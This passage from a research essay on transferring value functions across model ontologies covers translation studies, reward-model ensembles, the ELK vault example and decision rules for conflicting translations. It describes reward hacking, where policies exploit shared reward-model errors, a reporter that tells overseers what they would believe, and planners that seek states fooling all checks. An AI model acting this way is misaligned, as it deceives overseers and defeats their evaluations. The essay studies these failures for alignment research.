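The experiments also varied the value function while keeping the translation fixed. For each concept, Sadeghi and Becker built a range of directions, from the mean difference to directions suited to probing. When translated by the ridge map from LLaMA to Qwen, three truthfulness directions from this range had 15, 41 and 64 per cent of the effect of Qwen's own mean difference. All three are reasonable ways of representing truthfulness in LLaMA. The test holds the value function U fixed, so it would not detect this variation, which is much larger here than any difference between the two maps on truthfulness.

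The probe for a third concept, "unknown", uses the model's state before it answers a factual question to predict whether all six of the model's attempts will fail. Carried probes kept 89 to 96 per cent of the above-chance AUROC. But the models agreed only moderately on which questions they could not answer, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The correct verdict on a question can therefore differ between the old model and the new one. When two translations conflict on such a question, the old model's answer cannot be used to decide which is right.

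### Six methods and three random seeds

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, compared more methods across more models. They translated activations between seven language models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, which gives 42 ordered pairs. They trained a probe on one model to judge whether its answer to a trivia question was wrong, then applied the probe to activations translated from another model.

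The six methods differ mainly in how they match the models' layers. The terminal method pairs the two models' last layers, and the relative-depth method pairs layers that are the same fraction of the way through each model. Command-V also pairs layers by relative depth and fits a separate linear regression for each pair. CKA and HOT (hierarchical optimal transport) use similarity measures to build each layer from a mixture of layers. Sudakov and colleagues' own method, MATCHA, learns the mixture and lets it vary with the input.

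The table gives recall and AUROC for each method. Recall measures fit as the share of translated activations that land closest to the correct one, as top-1 accuracy did for vec2vec. AUROC measures how well the carried probe performs. "Deeper" and "shallower" refer to the number of layers, and the arrow points from the model whose activations were translated to the model with the probe.

| Method | Equal depth: recall | AUROC | Deeper → shallower: recall | AUROC | Shallower → deeper: recall | AUROC |
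|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 0.716 | 0.647 | 0.759 | 0.634 | – | – |
| Relative depth | 0.727 | 0.646 | 0.757 | 0.654 | 0.686 | 0.664 |
| CKA | 0.544 | 0.549 | 0.634 | 0.593 | 0.567 | 0.597 |
| Command-V | 0.541 | 0.589 | 0.617 | 0.605 | 0.627 | 0.601 |
| HOT | 0.030 | 0.642 | 0.041 | 0.639 | 0.037 | 0.652 |
| MATCHA | 0.833 | 0.683 | 0.847 | 0.658 | 0.808 | 0.693 |

A translation that fits better does not reliably give better verdicts. HOT almost never identifies the right activation, but its probe results are close to those of the relative-depth method, which usually does. A translation can apparently lose most of the detail and still preserve a rough yes-or-no judgment. Conversely, the terminal and relative-depth methods have almost the same recall when the activations come from the deeper model (0.759 and 0.757), but their AUROCs differ by 0.020, several times the variation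 between random seeds.

Of the methods in the study, these two come closest to being rival translations that tie. But recall is not the loss they were trained to minimise, and the relative-depth method does better on the other three retrieval measures. Most of the remaining methods differ too much in fit to belong to the same near-optimal set.

Repeated training runs of a single method are better candidates because they share the data, loss and architecture. Sudakov and colleagues trained four of the methods with three random seeds each. The standard deviation of the AUROC across seeds was 0.002 to 0.009, so choosing a different seed hardly changes the average.

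That doesn't show that the verdicts are stable. With an AUROC of 0.69, two runs of MATCHA could be equally accurate and still order up to 62 per cent of pairs differently. For the terminal and relative-depth methods in the deeper-to-shallower case, the limits are 2 and 71 per cent. The closer a probe is to chance, the less we can infer about single cases from its average. Each figure is also an average over 6 or 18 pairs of models, so a gain for one pair can cancel a loss for another.

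An experimenter with the trained maps could make the missing measurement with little new work, by recording the probe's verdict on every question under each seed and counting the questions where the verdicts differ. Three seeds would give only a lower bound on the ambiguity, but it would be the first such figure for translations between language models.

### One translation, many concepts

Chen and colleagues used one translation for many concepts, and their results show how much individual concepts can differ from the average. They fitted linear maps between the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. For each of 20 European languages, they computed a direction that makes a model answer English prompts in that language. They then mapped each direction to the other model and counted how many of 163 prompts it answered in the right language.

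The smaller model's own directions worked for 54 per cent of prompts, averaged over the 20 languages. Directions carried from the larger model worked for 29 per cent, which suggests that the translation keeps about half of the effect. Hardly any language behaves like this average:

| Language | Smaller model's own direction | Direction carried from the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% |
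| French | 83% | 77% |
| Dutch | 67% | 64% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% |
| Polish | 62% | 18% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% |

The carried direction worked for at least 60 per cent of prompts in each of six languages, but for less than 10 per cent in each of ten others. An analyst who tested only German and French would have judged the translation excellent.

Languages that are more common in web text transferred better. This would be expected if the text used to fit the map barely constrains it in the directions that rare languages use. The formula for linear maps predicts a wide range of scores in such directions, so rival maps with almost the same loss could produce very different scores for Latvian but similar scores for German. Chen and colleagues didn't compare rival maps on this task, so the prediction is untested.

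They suspect that missing data also explains a weaker result. Directions that make a model follow formatting instructions often worked poorly when transferred between models. They had computed these directions on prompts containing special formatting markers, which never occur in the ordinary web text they used to fit the map.

When vectors were carried from the smaller model to the larger one, some worked better than the larger model's own. The larger model's own French vector produced French for 9 per cent of prompts, while the one carried from the smaller model produced it for 69 per cent. Dutch, Italian and Portuguese showed the same pattern. A score relative to the receiving model's own vector can therefore be misleading, because that vector may be poor.

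Probes also transferred unevenly. Chen and colleagues transferred probes between two small Pythia models on eight classification tasks. The probes used a few features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Most of the probes worked reasonably well after transfer, but those for programming languages and human languages did not. Performance recovered when Chen and colleagues retrained the final readout on the same transferred features, so the information had survived the translation but the original readout no longer worked. In value transfer, retraining the readout would require labelled judgments in the new model, which the translation is supposed to make unnecessary.

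They also sorted individual features in GPT-2 into structural features, which respond to the form of a sentence (such as the last comma in a list), and semantic features, which respond to its meaning (such as a mention of food). The structural features transferred fairly consistently, while the semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Across the model pairs, a few features appeared to reverse their effect. Harm and preference depend mostly on meaning, so value-relevant features probably belong to the less predictable group. If so, finding that one value-relevant feature transfers well would be only weak evidence that another will.

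### Reward models that are equally accurate

Studies of reward models provide the case-by-case counts that the translation studies lack. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three model sizes. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each result five times on the same judgment data, again with different seeds. The tasks were to rate summaries of Reddit posts, rate the helpfulness of an assistant's replies, and judge whether a news summary was faithful to the article.

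The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they agreed with people's preferences about replies 69.2 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. For the Reddit summaries, the figures were 71.4 per cent and 0.8 points. Most of the models belong to the same near-optimal set under the usual tolerance of 1 to 3 per cent.

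Eisenstein and colleagues then used the reward models for best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The table gives the share of prompts for which two of the largest reward models picked different answers.

| Answers to choose from | Summaries, different pretraining | Summaries, same pretraining | Replies, different pretraining | Replies, same pretraining |
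|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 14% | 19% | 14% |
| 4 | 38% | 26% | 33% | 25% |
| 8 | 50% | 35% | 46% | 37% |
| 16 | 60% | 43% | 56% | 45% |
| 32 | 68% | 50% | 66% | 53% |

When choosing one of 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed 55 to 61 per cent of the time across all three model sizes and both tasks. Larger models did no better. Random choices would differ 94 per cent of the time, so the models agree considerably more than they would by chance. But a user who saw only their accuracy would have no reason to expect that replacing one with another would change most of the choices.

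How often two models choose different answers depends as much on the number of options as on the difference between the models. If their scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the models rank a fraction arccos(r)/π of pairs in opposite orders. Disagreement on 19 per cent of pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.83, which most people would call high. Yet the same two models pick different winners from 16 answers in 56 per cent of cases, because the best few answers often have similar scores. Counting how often preferences between two options reverse can therefore make a system look much more stable than it will be when it chooses from many.

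The scores suggest that a changed choice often matters only moderately. For replies, a randomly chosen answer had an average score of 0.59. The best of 16 answers averaged 2.10 from the reward model that picked it and 1.82 from models with different pretraining, so 81 per cent of the improvement over a random answer remained under those models' scores. For summaries the figure is 76 per cent. The models often give different answers the top score but score both well, so verdicts about which answer is best are probably less stable than verdicts about whether an answer is acceptable.

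These counts also probably understate the ambiguity of the whole set. They compare two models at a time, but a prompt counts as ambiguous if any two of the 25 disagree. The 25 models are also random retrainings, and nobody searched for the reward model that would reverse the most choices. For Marx and colleagues' classifiers, this kind of search found far more conflicts than simple refitting did.

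Eisenstein and colleagues varied the reward model, which corresponds to U, and left the answers as text that every reward model could process, so their figures can't be used as estimates for translations. They do show that reward models with nearly equal average accuracy can still choose different answers in most cases. Changing the pretraining seed also had a larger effect than changing only the fine-tuning seed. Pretraining determines how a reward model represents text before it is trained on preferences, so this suggests that differences in representation affect the final choice.

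Disagreement also grew when they trained a language model to score well on one reward model. At regular intervals, they sampled five new summaries for each prompt and compared how different reward models ranked them. The rankings became less similar over time, especially when training allowed the language model to move far from its starting point. An agent that optimises a translated value function might likewise reach states where the near-optimal translations conflict, even if they agreed on almost every state it had visited before. Testing the translations before the agent is trained would miss those conflicts.

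### What combining reward models fixed

One response to disagreement is to combine several reward models into an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five and combined their scores in several ways, including the mean, median and minimum. They judged the results by how often a larger reward model, trained on the same preferences, preferred the chosen answer to one from the starting language model.

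| How the answer was chosen, largest size | Summaries, best of 64 | Replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The ensembles with different pretraining seeds did best, which fits the earlier result that these models disagree more. Their mistakes are less alike, so more of them cancel out. Taking the minimum score was generally worse than taking the mean. A judge trained on the same data might share the ensembles' mistakes, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used a separate language model, PaLM 2, to compare answers. Its comparisons also favored the ensembles over single reward models, but for replies they showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble.

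Ensembles helped more when the language model was trained on the scores. With the smallest reward models and a weak penalty for moving away from the starting point, a language model trained on a single reward model for replies got an average score of −0.35 from the larger judge. Training on an ensemble whose members shared pretraining raised the average to 0.04, and training on one whose members had different pretraining raised it to 1.22. Doubling the penalty raised these scores to 1.03, 1.50 and 1.75. Even with the best ensemble, the score was lower under the weaker penalty, so the ensemble had reduced the exploitation of errors in the reward models but not ended it.

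The remaining failures came from errors that all the reward models in an ensemble shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, about half of its replies were lists, compared with about 8 per cent of the replies in the preference data. Lists were about equally common among the replies people chose in that data and the ones they rejected, so people had not preferred them. Reddit summaries became twice as long and copied more of the original post. When news summaries were rewarded for being faithful to the article, the language model learned to write very short ones with few numbers, which left less to get wrong. Ensembles gave only small improvements on that task, because every reward model rewarded the same strategy.

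Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to distance from the training data. The reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree about cases near the boundary between good and bad answers, where disagreement is a useful warning. Far from the training data, they can all extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction. Training a language model on their scores pushes its answers into that region, where the reward models agree on high scores for bad answers and so disagreement no longer reveals the error.

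## Can all good translations agree and still be wrong?

Near-optimal translations can all give the same verdict because they share the same error. Shared errors have several possible causes, and each needs a different remedy.

### The right translation may be outside the set

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, using a detailed model to predict what the cameras will show. Its owners see only the footage. The system's model may contain the information that the diamond is gone even when the footage looks normal, so the owners train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions by reading the model's internal state. They can train it only on questions people can answer.

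The reporter is a translation from the system's model to the owners' model, in which the diamond is either present or gone. Two different reporters can fit the training answers. One gives the answer that the system's model implies, and the other gives the answer a person would believe after watching the footage. They agree whenever the footage is accurate. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the first reporter answers "gone" and the second answers "present".

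The test exposes the problem if both reporters are in the near-optimal set and the cases include a covered camera, because the two reporters then give conflicting answers. The conflict shows that the diamond's safety is in doubt, but not which reporter is right.

The test fails if the set contains only the second reporter. Suppose misleading footage led people to answer 30 of 1,000 training questions wrongly. The second reporter reproduces all 1,000 answers, but the first disagrees with those 30, so its error rate is 3 per cent and a tolerance of 1 per cent excludes it. A penalty on complexity can also exclude it if predicting human beliefs takes a simpler map than reading the system's model. If every remaining translation predicts human beliefs, they all report that the diamond is safe, and they agree only because the set excludes the right translation.

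Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who works on extending concepts to new models, thinks the wrong reading often fits best. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he imagines an AI trained on videos of happy people. The goal "make videos of happy people" fits the training data perfectly, while "make people happy" fits it slightly less well. But he expects the second goal to fit far better than anything about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter, so once someone rules out the first, the next-best candidate should be close to what people want. He believes this strongly but says he has not proved it.

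If he is right, a wider tolerance would bring the right translation into the set. In the vault example, the analyst could estimate how often people answer the training questions wrongly and set ε at least that high. If the verdict "the diamond is safe" flips at an error rate of 3 per cent, and about 3 per cent of the training answers are wrong, a reader has no reason to trust it.

The cases must also include some in which the rival readings give different results. Armstrong's group used images of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". A classifier trained on these could rely on the face or the word, and only images in which the two conflict, such as an unsmiling face with "happy" written on it, can show which one it uses. Armstrong argues that unlabelled data from the new setting can reveal which features no longer occur together, so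 nobody has to guess them all in advance. Unlabelled footage from the vault would help in the same way only if some of it showed a covered camera and the system's model represented the difference.

### The fit loss may favour the wrong translation

Even when the right candidate is available, it may not have the lowest loss. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) measured how often this happens when researchers use neural networks to model human vision. Their data came from an experiment in which people saw three photographs and picked the odd one out. For each of 20 vision networks, they fitted a linear map on the network's representation of the photographs to predict 4.5 million of these choices.

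Avitan and Golan then replaced the people with one of the fitted networks, which produced artificial choices with enough randomness to match the variability of human answers. They tested how well each of the 20 networks predicted these choices with a newly fitted linear map. The network that produced the choices should have predicted them best. They repeated this 600 times for each amount of data, using every network as the source in turn.

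With a few thousand training choices, the network that had produced them was the best predictor of them less than 20 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent by chance. The figure was still below 50 per cent with 100,000 choices and below 80 per cent with 4.2 million. The errors were systematic. A version of OpenAI's CLIP was often the best predictor of choices that other networks had produced, and four of the 20 networks ranked worse than second on average at predicting their own choices.

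The flexibility of the maps seems to cause much of the problem. The networks whose representations changed most during fitting were harder to identify. Restricting the maps made the right network easier to identify but made the networks less accurate at predicting real human choices. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights didn't help.

These were rival networks, each with its own map, whereas the test compares rival maps between two fixed models, so the results don't give an error rate for translations. They are a good reason to distrust the single best fit, which is also why the test is run. On the real human choices, several networks came close to the highest possible accuracy and none was significantly better than all the others. A verdict that is the same under all of those tied networks is sure to be right only if the right network is among them. Avitan and Golan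 point out that in real research it never is, because the human brain is not one of the candidates.

Some losses can be low even when the two models have nothing relevant in common. Model stitching joins the early layers of one network, the sender, to the later layers of another, the receiver, through a small fitted layer called a stitch. Researchers often take high accuracy in the combined network as evidence that the two networks represent similar information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that accuracy can be high even when the networks represent different information.

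They trained a sender on plain patches of colour and a receiver on greyscale handwritten digits, then trained and tested the stitch on the colour patches, with one colour standing for each digit. The receiver scored 99 per cent on its own digits, and the combined network scored 100 per cent on the colours, wherever they placed the stitch. They also replaced the sender with random numbers grouped into clusters, one per class. When they stitched these clusters into a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy was 97 to 100 per cent at four of the six places they tried, compared with 76 per cent for the intact network on its photographs. They also stitched a network to itself after moving every label up by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This worked too, especially in the later layers.

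Smith and colleagues' explanation is that a stitch needs only well-separated clusters. It can map each cluster to whichever class the labels specify, whatever the cluster represents. When they spread out each random cluster, increasing the overlap, accuracy fell.

An invariant verdict could go wrong in the same way. In one of their datasets, every 0 has a red background and every 1 a green one. Suppose the old value function, applied to the receiver, rates even digits as good. Every accurate stitch from the colour network maps red to 0, so red is rated good under all of them. If the colour network is then shown a 1 on a red background, it will presumably still respond to the colour, and the odd digit will be rated good under every stitch.

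*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the failure to standard stitching, which does not account for which input changes each network ignores. It argues that matching only the final outputs is too loose, and that matching all activations at the stitch is too strict because the receiver's later layers don't use all of them. Its proposed loss trains the stitch so that those later layers respond as they would in the intact network.

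A loss of this kind should help with the red 1. A sender that keeps only colour has no information about handwriting, so no stitch from it could reproduce the responses to individual digits, and every stitch would have a high loss. But some stitches would still count as near-optimal, because that depends on how close their loss is to the lowest achievable loss, L\*, however high L\* is. These stitches could all agree and still be poor. The analyst therefore has to report L\* and compare it with the loss between two models known to share the relevant information.

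### The old concept may have no counterpart, or two

A high L\* can also mean that the new model contains nothing that matches the old concept. As de Blanc notes, a quantum model may make no reference to atoms. A value function that counts atoms could still have a best-fitting translation, and perhaps several translations that agree, because the fitting procedure returns a result even when nothing matches.

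All good translations can agree on a judgment and still be wrong. Suppose that someone objects to betting, then adopts a model in which every decision under uncertainty is a bet. If every good translation maps buying a house and crossing the road to "bet", they all imply that both are wrong. Hardly anyone who objected to betting would accept this. Such a person would more likely decide that they had objected to something narrower, such as gambling for money, or drop the objection.

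Armstrong calls it model splintering when the features or concepts on which someone built a goal break down. He regards it as a matter of degree, from a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to a change in the basic objects of physics. Some concepts have one clear successor, as energy did after relativity, even though relativity changed the concept slightly. Temperature has two successors, the physicist's quantity (the rate at which energy changes with entropy) and how hot or cold something feels.

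Good translations can all agree and still be wrong when the loss used to fit them already favors one meaning of an ambiguous concept. The word "warm" once covered both temperature and how warm something feels. Suppose that an old value function prefers warm surfaces, and that the analyst fits translations to thermometer readings. Every good translation then gives a metal bench and a wooden bench the same score on a cold morning, because they are at the same temperature. But the metal feels colder, so the equal scores are wrong if the person cared about comfort.

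Sometimes no data about the world would settle the matter. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes two people with similar moral views who both object to coercion. Both come to think of a mind as made of parts that can put pressure on one another, for example through guilt. Their judgments could have been identical up to this point, but one decides that only coercion of other people counts, while the other decides that coercion within a mind is bad too and starts to put less moral pressure on himself.

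If the set contains both extensions of "coercion", the test reports a conflict, as it should. But if the old model cannot represent parts of a mind, and the fitting procedure maps them all to "not a person", every translation will agree that coercion within a mind is harmless, even though no one has considered whether it is.

Armstrong's mathematical approach suggests a partial check, which is to translate the new model's probabilities into the old features and compare them with the old model's probabilities. For example, treating a gas as identical bouncing atoms can reproduce the ideal gas law, so the new model only refines the old one. With several kinds of atom the law may fail, and the comparison then reveals errors in the old model. An analyst could use this check to find the situations in which an old concept stops working, and be suspicious when translations agree there. But the check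 only tests predictions, and both people in the coercion example could pass it. Only the people who hold the values can say which successor they meant, and they may have meant neither.

People's earlier judgments may be a poor guide to how their concepts should be extended. Armstrong cites the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a successful example. A translation fitted closely to how the sentence's writers applied it would exclude women, and so might every near-optimal rival. Those who think the extension was right must then accept that a good extension can contradict the judgments it started from. The test measures fit to the old model, so it can't identify such an extension as good.

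### A planner may search for the shared errors

The remaining problem arises when a planner uses the translations to choose what to do. Suppose that it accepts an option only if every sampled translation approves. Each of k translations might wrongly approve a bad option with probability q, independently of the others. There might also be a probability s that the option exploits an error they all share. The probability that a bad option passes is then

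s + (1 − s) · qᵏ

If q is 0.1 and s is 0.0001, the probability is about 0.00011 with five translations and 0.00010 with ten. Extra translations quickly make the contribution from independent errors negligible, but they cannot bring the probability below s.

If one bad option in 10,000 exploits a shared error, an analyst who tests 100 bad options has only about a 1 per cent chance of finding one that does. A planner that examines 10,000 bad options has a 63 per cent chance, and one that examines a million is almost certain to find one. If these options score higher than good ones, a planner that maximises the score will pick one whenever it finds one. The analyst may therefore find no errors in ordinary cases even though the planner will choose an option that exploits one.

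With linear translations, a planner doesn't need luck to do this. Under each translation M, the features of the new state have weights wᵀM in the final score. If the correct weights are not a linear combination of the sampled ones, some state scores 1 under every sampled translation and −100, or any other number, under the correct one. States in language models have thousands of features, so a handful of samples will almost never rule out such a state.

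For example, let the new state have three features, with typical sizes in the data of 1, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Translation | Weights in the score | Extra loss | Score of (1, 0, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Sample 1 | (1, 0.1, 0) | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Sample 2 | (1, −0.1, 0) | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Right translation | (1, 0, −0.1) | 0.0001 | −1 |

The samples differ only in the weight they give the second feature. If a planner leaves this feature at 0 and makes the third very large, all the samples give the resulting state the same good score, although the state is bad.

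This argument assumes that the planner can reach such a state, and that shared errors exist and raise the score. In the example, the score under the right translation stays positive until the third feature exceeds 10, which is 100 times its typical size, so a planner confined to states like those in the data could not exploit this error. Nobody has measured whether translations share errors that raise the score, but the reward-model ensembles that all favoured lists show that this can happen when a system trains against several judges at once.

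The best reply is to rerun the test on the option the planner chose, searching for a near-optimal translation that reverses the verdict. The exact formula does this immediately for linear maps. With ‖w‖ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, it gives the state (1, 0, 20) a range from −1 to 3, so the approval was never invariant over the whole set. The analyst could also list the options before fitting any translation, which leaves the planner little to search. Neither remedy helps if the right translation is outside the set, and a planner that searches widely will then keep finding options that every translation in the set gets wrong.

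### Some concepts may have only one good translation

Wentworth and Lorell give the strongest reason to think that these problems are avoidable, at least for well-chosen concepts. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models contain different hidden variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. In value transfer, Alice's model can stand for the old one and Bob's for the new one. The theorem has three conditions:

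- The agents agree on the probabilities of two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂.
- In each model, the hidden variable explains everything that connects X₁ and X₂. Once its value is known, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Either set of observations is enough on its own to determine Λᴬ.

If all three hold, Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, so an exact translation from the new model to the old one exists. For any fixed value of Λᴮ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the value of Λᴬ computed from X₁ is independent of the value computed from X₂. But the two values are always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Each value of Λᴮ therefore allows only one value of Λᴬ.

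Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets the last two conditions a natural latent. They also prove a converse: given the first two conditions, Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, only if hers is a natural latent. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, so Alice's has to be computable from either one alone.

The theorem has a consequence for the test that they don't discuss. Write λ(b) for the correct old value of a new state b. Since the observations determine Λᴬ, an observation that is possible in state b is impossible under any old value except λ(b). Suppose that the fit loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the new model's predictions about X₁ and X₂ to the predictions made through φ. Then

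L(φ) − L\* = average over b of −log φ(λ(b) | b)

The right translation therefore has the lowest loss. Every translation in the near-optimal set gives wrong old values an average probability of at most ε. If ε is 0.01 nats and the value function depends only on Λᴬ and runs from 0 to 100, the transferred scores are off by at most 1 point on average. Agreement within the set would then be evidence that the verdict is right, except where scores are close. This holds only if the two models use the same names for their observations. Otherwise, a mirrored corridor still has two perfect translations.

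Alice can check the last condition without seeing Bob's model by trying to compute her variable from each set of observations separately. People who want their values to carry over to a new model could therefore try to state them using variables that pass this check.

An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine some shared quantity and are otherwise independent. The temperature of a gas approximately meets this condition. So does the unknown bias of a die, since the first 500 rolls and the next 500 give nearly the same estimate. Many variables will fail it, including a harm that leaves a trace in only one place.

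Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that different minds tend to share concepts anyway. Children learn new words from a handful of examples, and researchers can often merge parts of separately trained neural networks. Smith and colleagues found that clusters of random numbers can also be joined to a trained network, which weakens the second point.

Real concepts will usually meet the conditions only approximately. Let r be the largest uncertainty about Λᴬ that remains after seeing only one of the two sets of observations, and m the error in the assumption that Λᴮ explains their connection. Both are measured in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The uncertainty about Λᴬ that remains once Λᴮ is known is then at most

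m + 2r

In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Λᴬ records whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch, and Λᴮ is the bias. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so m is 0. The batches usually have the same majority, so r is only 0.058 bits. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, so the best guess from the bias is wrong at most 6 per cent of the time. The actual error rate is about 1.3 per cent, and most of the errors occur when the coin is nearly fair.

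We can learn little about rare situations from these averages. Suppose that the diamond is in the vault half the time, and that a camera and a scale each show whether it is there. In one situation in a thousand, though, a photograph of the diamond covers the camera. The camera alone leaves only about 0.006 bits of uncertainty, so the diamond's presence is very nearly a natural latent. A reporter that always relies on the camera would be wrong in only one situation in 2,000, which is well within the error that the approximate theorem allows, but all of those errors would occur when the camera was covered and the diamond was gone.

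## What should be decided when good translations disagree?

When near-optimal translations give conflicting verdicts, someone still has to choose, and the usual decision rules choose differently. Suppose that an agent has three plans, and that the near-optimal set contains three translations, which give the plans these transferred values:

| Plan | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₃ | Average | Lowest value | Largest regret |
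|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0 | 6.33 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

Four common rules use these numbers as follows.

- Unanimity ranks one plan above another only if it has a higher value under every translation. B beats C by 1 point under all three, which rules out C. A beats B by 6 and 5 points under the first two translations but loses by 4 under the third, so A and B remain unranked.
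- The equal-weight average of A is (10 + 9 + 0)/3 = 6.33. B averages 4 and C averages 3, so this rule picks A.
- The worst-case rule, which economists call maximin, picks the plan with the highest minimum. A can be worth 0 and B is always worth 4, so it picks B.
- Minimax regret compares each plan with the best plan under the same translation. The best values are 10, 9 and 4. A falls short of them by 0, 0 and 4, B by 6, 5 and 0, and C by 7, 6 and 1. The rule picks the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest, which is A.

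### Plans that unanimity leaves unranked

Ordinary expected utility theory assumes completeness, which means that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, drop this assumption and keep the others. They prove that the remaining preferences always amount to unanimity across some set of utility functions. A lottery p is at least as good as a lottery q exactly when

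Σₓ p(x) · u(x) ≥ Σₓ q(x) · u(x) for every u in the set

where x runs over the possible prizes. Each translation supplies one such utility function, U∘φ, so an agent that requires unanimity across the near-optimal set satisfies every standard axiom except completeness. Its rankings also need no weights. B beats C under each translation, so it beats C under any weighted average of them.

Two plans can be unranked without being equally good. If A and B were equally good, adding 0.1 to A under every translation would make it better than B. But the improved A is still worse than B under the third translation, so the two stay unranked. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this kind of missing ranking a preferential gap. It discusses an AI shutdown proposal that deliberately gives the agent such gaps. Under the proposal, the agent should not mind shifting probability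 between futures that differ in when it shuts down, and complete preferences would generally make it mind.

The main objection to unanimity is that it often gives no answer. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, adds an assumption he calls inertia, under which a person keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability distribution in a set. Bewley varies the probabilities and not the utilities, but the rule applies to utilities in the same way. The outcome then depends on where the agent starts. An agent that starts at C moves to B and stops there, because A is not unanimously better than B, while an agent that starts at A stays there. Bewley admits that the indeterminacy may count as a defect, and that inertia is an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it.

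Inertia does protect the agent from being exploited, because it makes the agent refuse to swap A for B when neither is better. Without inertia, the agent might make that swap and then trade B for A minus a fee of 0.1. It would end with values of 9.9, 8.9 and −0.1, which are worse under every translation than those of the plan it started with.

Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, thinks that unanimity keeps too many options. He calls an option admissible only if it has the highest expected value under at least one probability distribution that the decision-maker has not ruled out. His example has two gambles and the option of doing nothing. With two translations in place of his two states of the world, the payoffs are:

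| Option | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 55 | −45 |
| Second gamble | −45 | 55 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Neither gamble beats doing nothing under both translations, so unanimity keeps all three options, but Levi's rule excludes doing nothing. If x is the weight on φ₁, the first gamble is worth 100x − 45, which is positive when x is above 0.45, and the second is worth 55 − 100x, which is positive when x is below 0.55. So for every x, at least one gamble beats doing nothing.

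If the payoffs change to 45 and −55, doing nothing is best whenever x is between 0.45 and 0.55, so it becomes admissible again. Unanimity treats the two versions alike, which Levi considers a serious defect. But his rule depends on allowing mixed weights. An analyst who counted only the two translations would rule out doing nothing in both versions, because one of the gambles is best under each translation. The analyst would also rule out every compromise that comes second under both translations.

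Levi lets a decision-maker use the worst case to choose among admissible options. Of the three plans, A and B are admissible, and this tie-breaker picks B. Under this rule, the choice between two options can depend on what else is available. When the only options are the first gamble and doing nothing, both are admissible and the tie-breaker picks doing nothing. Adding the second gamble makes doing nothing inadmissible, which commits the agent to a gamble that could lose 45 points. Levi accepts this as a consequence of not having a single ranking, but a designer who worries about irreversible harm may find it harder to accept.

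### What the other rules depend on

Averages depend on how the analyst counts translations. Suppose the search returns three near-copies of the third translation instead of one. A's average becomes (10 + 9 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 3.8, and B now wins with 4, although the plans and the models haven't changed. Random restarts can easily produce such copies, because a local search ends most often at the translations that are easiest to reach. Weighting each translation by its fit hardly helps, since everything in the near-optimal set fits about equally well. The other three rules give the same answer however many copies there are.

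Averaging also needs values on a common scale. Translations provide one because they all use the same old value function U, so 4 points under φ₁ are worth the same as 4 points under φ₃. Rewards learned separately have no common scale, because each is known only up to rescaling. Multiplying the third column by 10, for example, leaves every ranking within it unchanged, but averaging switches to B, whose average rises to 16 while A's stays at 6.33. Minimax regret also switches to B, because A's largest regret becomes 40. If only the overall scale of U is unknown, one factor multiplies all three columns and no rule changes its choice.

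Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, studied intermediate cases for sums of different people's welfare. Earlier writers had assumed that such sums were either fully comparable or not comparable at all, and Sen developed a continuum of assumptions between the two.

The same idea would help an analyst who reran the test with several value functions as well as several translations. Suppose that the columns have unknown scale factors s₁, s₂ and s₃. A has a higher total than B if

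6s₁ + 5s₂ > 4s₃

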